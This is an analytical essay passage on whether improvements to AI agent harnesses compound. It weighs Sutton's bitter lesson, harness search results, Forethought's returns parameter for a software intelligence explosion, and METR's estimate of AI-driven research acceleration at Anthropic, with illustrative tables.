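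In *Harness engineering*, OpenAI's best-known account of its harness work, Lopopolo (2026) reports that a team spent five months building an internal product in which Codex wrote every line. The product came to roughly a million lines, according to InfoQ (2026), and the engineers' work shifted to designing the environment in which the agents operated. The team estimates that building the product took about a tenth of the time that writing it by hand would have taken, but there was no second team for comparison, and OpenAI sells Codex.

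The evidence for removals at OpenAI is better than testimony because Codex's source code is public. Barbaste and colleagues found that the prompts for its newest models no longer contain rules against committing code unasked or adding unrequested extras. Software settings now control such behavior. Mistral deleted a similar "Never Commit" rule. The developers may have removed these rules because newer models behave well without them, or because a setting is easier to enforce than an instruction. An OpenAI engineer quoted by Willison (2026) says that OpenAI trains its Codex models with the Codex harness present, which would help a model learn to behave this way without being told. Training experiments have shown that models can learn procedures like this.

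### Sutton's argument applied to harnesses

Sutton drew his bitter lesson from the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In chess, deep search beat programs built around human knowledge of the game. He concluded that researchers should give systems general methods for discovering knowledge rather than the knowledge itself.

A hand-written workflow looks like the kind of knowledge Sutton warned about. A rule to build one feature at a time is a programmer's opinion about how to write software. If training gives the next model a better sense of when to divide a job, the rule becomes useless, or harmful if the model would have chosen differently. Anthropic argues this about many parts of a harness in its posts, and McAteer's account of models absorbing the harness into their weights is similar. Barbaste and colleagues argue more narrowly that most of a production harness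 is overhead on a benchmark.

This view predicts that instructions should age worst, and some evidence supports that. The eleven-system study cites an experiment called Agentic Harness Engineering, in which an AI evolved a harness that began with only a command line. Adding the evolved long-term memory alone raised the score by 5.6 points, tools alone by 3.3, and code that intervenes between steps alone by 2.2. Adding the evolved standing instructions alone lowered it by 2.3. The view also fits the surprising finding that none of the eleven agents searches code with embeddings. Embeddings convert text into numbers so that a search can find passages with similar meanings, and researchers have built many code search systems that use them. The eleven agents instead give the model plain keyword search and let it decide what to look for.

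The prediction that a harness's advantage shrinks as models improve has less support, since the crossed experiments confirmed it mainly for bug-fixing. The advantage may also shrink on other tasks once developers train their models on them as heavily as on bug-fixing. Nobody has yet tested one harness on the same set of long tasks across enough generations of models to tell.

Defenders of harnesses reply that much of a harness provides things other than knowledge of how to do a task. Training can teach a model how to use a database, but it can't put this morning's entries into the weights. A model can learn to ask before deleting files, but the right prompt might override that habit, so a company that needs a guarantee can't rely on it. Permissions, credentials and records of what happened have to exist outside the model. This reply seems right, and it explains why minimal harnesses never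 shrink to nothing. Even mini-SWE-agent's hundred lines give the model a command line, which gives it access to decades of software that people wrote for their own use.

But a part of the harness can be permanently necessary without producing further gains. Connecting an agent to a database makes new tasks possible, but connecting it again adds nothing. Better permissions make an agent safer to use, which may matter more than a few points on a benchmark, but they rarely help it find the next improvement. Most of the parts that stay necessary despite Sutton's argument are therefore one-time multipliers whose benefit lasts.

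Gu makes a stronger claim in *From Model Scaling to System Scaling*. He argues that once models are capable enough, progress on long tasks will depend as much on the system around them as on the models themselves. He writes performance over a long task as

*P* = Φ(*R*, *M*, *C*, *S*, *O*, *G*)

where *R* is the model's reasoning, *M* is memory, *C* is how the harness assembles the prompt, *S* is the choice of skills and tools, *O* is the control loop, and *G* is checking and permissions. Training a better model mainly improves *R*, and harness work improves the other five. Gu expects the bottlenecks to be memory that fills up with outdated or wrong entries, prompts that hold too much or the wrong things, and agents that pick the wrong skill.

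The formula lists what a developer can change. Gu says that Φ has no definite form and that the six factors aren't fully separate, since a stronger model can cope with a messier prompt. The formula therefore can't show that the five harness factors will matter as much as the first. That would require evidence that improving *M* or *C* keeps helping as *R* rises, and Gu cites mainly cases in which one redesign helped one model. He also uses his own harness, CheetahClaws, as an example. Still, the compaction results fit his description, because the harness feature and the better model helped more together than separately.

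### When a search writes the harness

Another reply is that Sutton's argument supports harness evolution. He recommended search and learning because both improve with more computation, and harness evolution is a form of search. An AI can test thousands of edits and keep what works without needing a programmer's opinions about software development. Liu and colleagues take this position when they propose "pretraining the harness", which means exposing it to ever more environments and ideas, much as training exposes a model to ever more text. Parts of a harness can also be learned directly. *HarnessBridge* (2026) puts a trained controller between the model and its environment. In tests with five models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, it used 8% to 91% fewer input tokens than the Terminus 2 harness, and no model solved fewer tasks.

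The comparison with Sutton's examples holds only if more search keeps producing better harnesses. Liu and colleagues report the size of their search but not how the results change with it. They write that complete searches cost too much for them to compare broader and deeper ones on a fixed budget, and that their counts "do not establish a scaling law". Other results are not encouraging. Wang and colleagues found that five rounds of harness evolution gave no average gain on new tasks, and a fixed improver in the Darwin Gödel Machine made most of its progress early. Unlike a chess program, a harness search has to run an agent to evaluate each candidate, often for hours, and the resulting score is noisy.

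A harness can go out of date no matter who or what wrote it. ObservationPack's rule to show long output in full exactly twice came from a search, but it is still a fixed rule that suits some models better than others. The four SoL-Pi changes took effect less often with Opus 5 than with the model they were developed on. By Sutton's reasoning, the search procedure has lasting value because a developer can rerun it for each new model, while the harness it produces is disposable. Liu and colleagues suggest something similar about what has lasting value.

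The bitter lesson is also about progress over decades, while most harness work is meant to help for a much shorter time. Sutton accepted that built-in knowledge helps at first. An edit that takes an afternoon and saves a company money for four months is worth making, even if the next model then makes it useless. A developer who repeats this with every model, by hand or by search, can stay permanently ahead of the bare model without the lead ever growing. The lead would grow only if each round of work made the next more productive, for instance because cheaper agents made a wider search affordable, and no one has yet measured that for a harness in commercial use.

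## Harness gains in models of an AI-driven software explosion

If better harnesses made agents better at AI research, the agents could find better ways to train models as well as build better harnesses, and the new models could improve the training methods again. Eth and Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), ask whether such a loop could keep accelerating with no new hardware. Their analysis starts at the point when AI can do every research task involved in building AI.

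If software becomes twice as efficient, a fixed stock of computers can run twice as many AI researchers. But the researchers use up the easy ideas first, so each further doubling takes more work. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is stronger.

### The returns parameter

In Forethought's simplest example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the software's efficiency. Two researchers then work on the next doubling, four on the one after, and so on.

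| Papers needed for each doubling | Months for each doubling | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 | Progress slows |
| 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 | Steady exponential growth |
| 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | Progress accelerates |

If the last pattern continued forever, the doublings would become infinitely fast after eight months. Physical limits would stop that, though possibly only after a great deal of progress.

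The central quantity is the returns parameter *r*, the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling of software needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the last but has twice as many researchers to do it, so it takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long. The doubling time stays constant when *r* is 1, shrinks when *r* is higher and grows when *r* is lower, so *r* = 1 is the same kind of threshold as ρ = 1 in the simple recurrence for harness gains.

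An *r* below 1 still allows fast progress for a while. If *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software would improve about thirtyfold in under a year.

To estimate *r*, Eth and Davidson compared the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort. For image recognition, the research group Epoch AI put *r* at 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson raised the estimate to between 1 and 4 to account for improvements these figures leave out. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had growing computing power for experiments, which researchers on fixed hardware would lack. They expect a value near the top of that range if prompting and harness work "can go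 a long way", so the usefulness of harnesses could determine whether *r* is above or below 1.

Part of their upward adjustment, perhaps as much as a factor of two, rests on the idea that harnesses, fine-tuning and faster ways of running a model multiply the gains from better training. If total software is the product of a training factor and a harness factor, their returns add:

*r* = *r*_training + *r*_harness

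Suppose each doubling of research effort doubles the training factor 0.8 times and the harness factor 0.4 times. Then *r* is 1.2 and progress accelerates, although neither factor would be enough alone. But *r*_harness includes only gains that continue as effort grows. A harness that made agents ten times as productive and then never improved again would add nothing to *r* from then on.

Multiplying the harness and training factors also overstates what harnesses contribute. In experiments that crossed harnesses with models, the same harness helped some models and hurt others. When a later model learns to do what a harness did, the harness factor shrinks as the training factor grows, so counting both in full counts the same gain twice.

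### Where the models put the harness

Forethought explicitly includes harnesses in its definition of software, such as code that links several models into an agent or gives a model a web browser. Forethought measures software by the research the AI can do. A new capability counts as a doubling of software if it adds as much cognitive output as running twice as many copies would. By this standard, a harness edit that raises a bug-fixing score by ten points but leaves the agent no better at designing experiments is almost no improvement in software.

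This definition also assumes that better software always increases research effort in Forethought's loop, and so speeds up improvement. Harness experiments by Lin and colleagues cast doubt on this assumption, because models that were better at tasks did not propose better harness edits. If the same were true of other kinds of research, gains on ordinary benchmarks would overstate the amount of feedback in the loop.

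Davidson and Houlden used the same theory to simulate how fast and how far an explosion might go. The simulation's main parameters are the initial speed-up when AI takes over the research, the distance to the limits of software, how quickly the benefit of adding parallel researchers declines, and *r*. None of these is specific to harnesses, but a better harness could raise the initial speed-up even if it had no effect on *r*.

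A model based on training efficiency may omit harness gains. Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a range of 5 to 14 months. That estimate compares models without harnesses or other later additions. To account for some of what it omits, Eth and Davidson combined it with the faster fall in the cost of running models, and settled on software efficiency doubling every six months. They didn't estimate a separate rate for harnesses.

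The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, models how much "effective compute" (training compute combined with improvements in algorithms) an AI would need to replace a company's human programmers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes three ways to set that amount: the length of tasks AI can complete, how much it speeds up programmers, and revenue. All three measure models working inside harnesses. A better harness would therefore look like progress in effective compute, and extending the trend would assume that harness gains continue at their past rate.

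### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best measurement of such a loop in practice. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

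According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main public evidence that Anthropic's models are improving faster is the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analyzing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI assistance caused about 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

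Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, conclude that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. METR's numbers imply roughly the same factor, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. The forecasters had not expected such a large effect, and all moved their forecasts for an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to 2027.

The headline figure does not separate harness gains from model gains. A better harness could raise the index unless the tests used the same harness throughout. The report also gives no breakdown by stage of model training, as Bot Mutiny notes. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't separate the gains themselves.

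Harnesses could also have contributed by making Anthropic's own researchers more productive. In an essay on AI building itself, Anthropic reports that the code its typical engineer merged per day began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and by the second quarter of 2026 had reached eight times the 2024 level. Anthropic warns that lines of code almost certainly overstate the productivity gain. Letting a model run code is a change to the harness, but the models also improved over the same period. To separate the two causes, Anthropic could give some teams its newest model in last year's harness and compare their research with that of teams using the same model in the current harness.

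Individual researchers must speed up by more than overall progress does, because progress comes from more training compute as well as better algorithms. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates the difference. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

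Finding those algorithms takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power is fixed, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labor. Improving algorithms two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much effective labor. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises her rough estimate to ten times as much. Anthropic staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times. Neither figure measures how much of the help came from the harness.

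A large one-time gain in productivity could also double the pace, so a doubled pace is not evidence that *r* is above 1. But Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the assessment found no strong diminishing returns either, and that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, so people were still part of the loop.

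### Three kinds of harness gain

How much harness gains affect AI progress depends on whether they happen once, continue at a steady rate, or speed up later gains. The three calculations below use the same growth figures and are illustrations, not forecasts.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that quarterly additions of AI computing capacity have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, which is a rough proxy for the growth of training compute. With Forethought's six-month doubling time, software efficiency grows fourfold a year, so effective compute grows tenfold. If METR's index rises by the same amount with each doubling of effective compute, doubling the index's pace would require effective compute to grow a hundredfold a year. The current pace probably already includes ordinary harness improvements, so the examples concern gains on top of it.

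If a new harness gives a single tenfold compute-equivalent gain while models improve a hundredfold a year, it puts agents six months ahead, because models would have made the same progress in that time without it. The lead then stays constant. If the training compute of leading models also grows four to five times a year, which is Epoch AI's older estimate, the lead would be about five months. At the slower pace before the acceleration, the lead would have been a year.

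If harness work gives another tenfold gain every year, growth rises from a hundredfold to a thousandfold a year, which is 50% more doublings per year.

| Effective compute, starting from 1 | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| No extra harness gain | 100 | 10,000 |
| A single tenfold gain at the start | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| A tenfold gain spread over each year | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

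After one year, the single gain and the steady stream are both six months ahead of growth without extra harness gains. After two years, the stream is a year ahead, while the single gain is still six months ahead. Such a stream would be very valuable even if its gains did not compound.

A gain that improves the system making the improvements affects *r* instead. Suppose that AI does all the research on fixed hardware and that *r* is 0.8 without harness gains, a value chosen only for illustration. Without more training compute, all progress must come from software, which currently doubles about every 2.3 months in the figures above.

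| Harness gain | *r* | Months for the first four doublings | Doublings within one year | Doublings within two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 2.3, 2.7, 3.2, 3.8 | 4 | 6 |
| AI researchers' output doubles once | 0.8 | 1.1, 1.3, 1.6, 1.9 | 6 | 9 |
| Continuing gains raise *r* by 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.3, 2.0, 1.8, 1.6 | 7 | unlimited in the model |

Doubling every AI researcher's output halves the time each later doubling takes, a much larger benefit than a few months' head start. Progress still slows down, because *r* has not changed. If *r* is 1.2, progress accelerates and the formula reaches infinity after about 21 months, though the actual process would hit some other limit first.

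The one-time gain stays ahead until about the tenth month. In the first six months, it completes four doublings, while the accelerating case completes two. A company that saw its research speed suddenly increase therefore couldn't tell at first which kind of gain it had.

To add 0.4 to *r*, harness work would have to multiply AI researchers' output by another 2.5 for every tenfold increase in cumulative research effort. No experiment has measured this. The Darwin Gödel Machine and *Hyperagents* recorded scores on coding and other tasks, not research output, and neither compared the gains from successive tenfold increases in effort.

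### Experiments, training runs and research without a grader

The last table leaves out the computing power that experiments need. If labor and experiments matter equally, as Cotra assumes, and researchers can't run more experiments, doubling AI researchers' output speeds up progress by only a factor of 1.4. Progress then accelerates only if *r* is above 2, because doubling the number of researchers no longer doubles research effort. That threshold applies to Forethought's earlier range of 1 to 4, because the range of 0.5 to 2 already includes a reduction for fixed hardware.

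However, better training methods reduce the computation each experiment needs, so the same computers can run more of them. If the number of experiments doubled whenever software did, the threshold would return to 1. A better harness can make an agent better at choosing and programming experiments, but it usually does little to reduce the computation needed to train the test model.

Eth and Davidson describe other ways around the compute shortage. Researchers can run small experiments and extrapolate, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. AI researchers could also catch bugs before a run starts and stop runs that have already answered the question. Good harnesses could help them do both, since harnesses ordinarily check code and monitor processes.

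Past progress may still be a poor guide to progress on fixed hardware. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses training methods that help little in small runs and much more in large ones. If past progress relied on such methods, some of the measured improvement in software depended on growing compute. Davidson expects the effect to be small, because companies probably measure progress every few months, and compute grows only modestly in that time. Harnesses may have a similar problem. Extra compaction didn't help Claude Sonnet 4.5 on BrowseComp but did help later models, so a harness search around one fixed model would miss gains that only a stronger model could use.

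A large model can also take months to train, which delays the next round of improvement however quickly researchers find ideas. Harness changes avoid this delay. Eth and Davidson argue that companies could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. For example, a thirtyfold gain could cut training time to a third and leave a tenfold gain for a better model. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent one.

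The lack of automatic graders is a harder problem for harness work, because harness evolution needs a score and much research has no quick one. A harness that makes an agent choose better research questions may take months to show its value. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports Epoch AI's test of open-ended research. Agents had to discover a machine-learning technique as useful as a recently published one that the models had never seen. In the published technique, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The best agents achieved only 15% of its performance gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

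This is a single comparison with one strong human idea, so it doesn't show that agents can't contribute to research. But METR's evidence also comes mainly from well-specified tasks, and Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how well those findings apply to more complex work. So an automatic loop could keep improving programming harnesses while choosing a research direction remained the bottleneck.

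### Faster cycles, nearer limits

Harness work is more likely than most research to continue on fixed hardware. An agent can edit a harness in minutes and test it the same day, without training a model, and every running copy can use the improvement immediately. If an agent made one edit a day during a three-month training run, and each edit raised research output by 1%, the ninety edits together would multiply output by about 2.4. For these reasons, Forethought lists harness work among the ways around both the shortage of experiments and the delay from training.

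Testing such small gains would be much slower than making the edits. A developer needs about 20,000 independent attempts with each harness to distinguish a 51% success rate from a 50% one with reasonable confidence. The Darwin Gödel Machine's tests cost about $6 per task, so comparing two harnesses this precisely would cost more than $200,000. Larger gains cost less to confirm, but developers find them first.

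There also seems to be less room for harness gains than for software gains in general. Eth and Davidson see no reason to think that the limits of AI software lie just above human ability, and they note that future models will probably train with far more computation than a human brain uses while growing up. Their argument covers everything software could do on the available hardware, including new ways to train, whereas a harness around one fixed model has a narrower range. In experiments, the first edits often gave the largest gains, and stricter tests of already capable harnesses found little improvement on new tasks. Fast cycles may therefore exhaust the available harness gains sooner without increasing the total.

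In that case, *r*_harness would be high just after a new model came out and fall towards zero as developers used up the gains its harness could provide. The next model might make new improvements possible, as happened with compaction. But harness gains would then arrive at the pace of model training, and developers would still have to wait for the next model, however quickly they could edit harnesses.
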